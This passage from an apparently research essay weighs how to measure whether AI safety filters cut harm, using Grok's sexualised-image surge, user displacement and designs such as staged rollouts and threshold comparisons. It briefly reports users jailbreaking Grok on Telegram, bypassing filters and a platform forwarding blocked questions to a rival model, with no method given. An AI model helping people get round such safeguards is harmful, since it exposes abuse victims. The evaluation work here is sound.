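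Even there, Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, a well-known open image model, at 11.7%. Evidently, people with unfiltered alternatives still cared about a convenient commercial product. These percentages don't show whether people moved there after X's restrictions. To find out, researchers would need to compare the weeks before and after and check whether newcomers arrived asking how to replace Grok.

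Blocked users don't need technical skill either. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where people request sexual images of someone and others make them. Some users stay with the same product and try to bypass its filter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a January 2026 report by the news site 404 Media about a Telegram channel whose members kept jailbreaking Grok.

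The surge is evidence that displacement is incomplete. Tools for undressing people in photos existed long before December 2025. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images in nine days, once people could make them for free with one sentence. Most of those users had probably not been making such images elsewhere, so many would probably not switch to another tool if Grok blocked them. The people on 4chan are more committed, and m is likely much higher for them.

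The harm can also change when users move to another tool. A picture made in a private app is still abuse, but fewer people may see it than one posted as a reply to the victim's photo. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people. Restricting Grok's public account probably reduced harassment even when users made the same pictures in the app.

In hacking and biology, m may be high because users have more at stake. The platform behind the chikungunya case automatically sent blocked questions to a competitor's model. In these fields, k depends on how much better the guarded model is than the alternatives. It is close to 1 for tasks that weaker models can also do, as with the Fable 5 bypass, and lower for tasks that only the strongest models can do.

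### Studies that could measure the effect

The simplest way to improve a before-and-after comparison is to repeat a fixed test on several products. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Products that did not change their safeguards can serve as a comparison group for one that did. Such tests involve no real victims, but they measure what a product will make, not what people use it for.

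A staggered rollout would come closer to measuring harm. A company turns on a filter for some accounts or countries first, and researchers compare the changes in the two groups:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A filter's effect can be estimated by comparing the change in harm in a group that gets the filter with the change in a group that waits for it. If reports of abuse fall from 200 to 80 in the first group and from 200 to 140 in the second, the filter accounts for 60 of the first group's 120-report drop. The other 60 would have happened anyway. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the filter.

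A randomised trial that left a working filter off for half of all users would be indefensible when the harm is child abuse imagery. The same objection applies to weapons, where the trial would also need to be very large. If one account in a million would cause serious harm and the filter halved that rate, each group would need about 47 million accounts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of all requesters got a sexualised image and a filter halved that share, 55 requesters in each group would give the same chance. Randomised trials therefore suit common and less severe harms, and cases where a company would introduce the filter gradually anyway.

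Government restrictions sometimes create natural experiments. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and Indonesia later lifted its block, so researchers could check whether reported image abuse fell and then rose in Indonesia but not in neighbouring countries. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Researchers could compare EU countries with others, unless companies apply the change worldwide. Users can also disguise their location, which would make the ban look less effective than it was.

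Another design compares requests just above and just below the classifier's threshold. If a system blocks everything that scores above 0.6, requests at 0.59 and 0.61 are almost the same, but only the first gets an answer. A company can compare what the two users do next, for example whether investigators later ban them for confirmed abuse. It could also vary the threshold at random between 0.55 and 0.65 for similar traffic. The company would not have to answer plainly dangerous requests, so the study could not measure the effect of blocking them. If the threshold includes a wide safety margin, most users near it are harmless, and the measured effect on harm could be close to zero even if the classifier stops serious attackers.

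Companies could also follow flagged accounts to see whether users give up, rephrase the request, open a new account or move to a competitor. If a classifier runs in the background before launch, as Anthropic's did in 2025, the users it would have blocked can serve as a comparison group. To follow users to a competitor, the companies would have to match their identities. Most flagged users may be innocent, and the study would put them under extended surveillance. Short retention periods protect them but limit how long a study can follow them. Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days, while the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI's system flagged the attacker's account.

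Data from outside the company can capture harm that moves to other tools, because victims' reports are counted whichever tool the offender used. Researchers could use helpline calls, police records or data from firms that respond to hacking. StopNCII, a service that creates digital fingerprints of intimate images so that platforms can block them, could count new submissions each week without showing anyone the images. These sources miss victims who never report or never learn that an image exists, and news coverage can increase reporting while abuse is falling. They also rarely show which AI model was used. Police and helplines could ask victims, but victims often won't know, and checking their answers would require account records from the AI companies.
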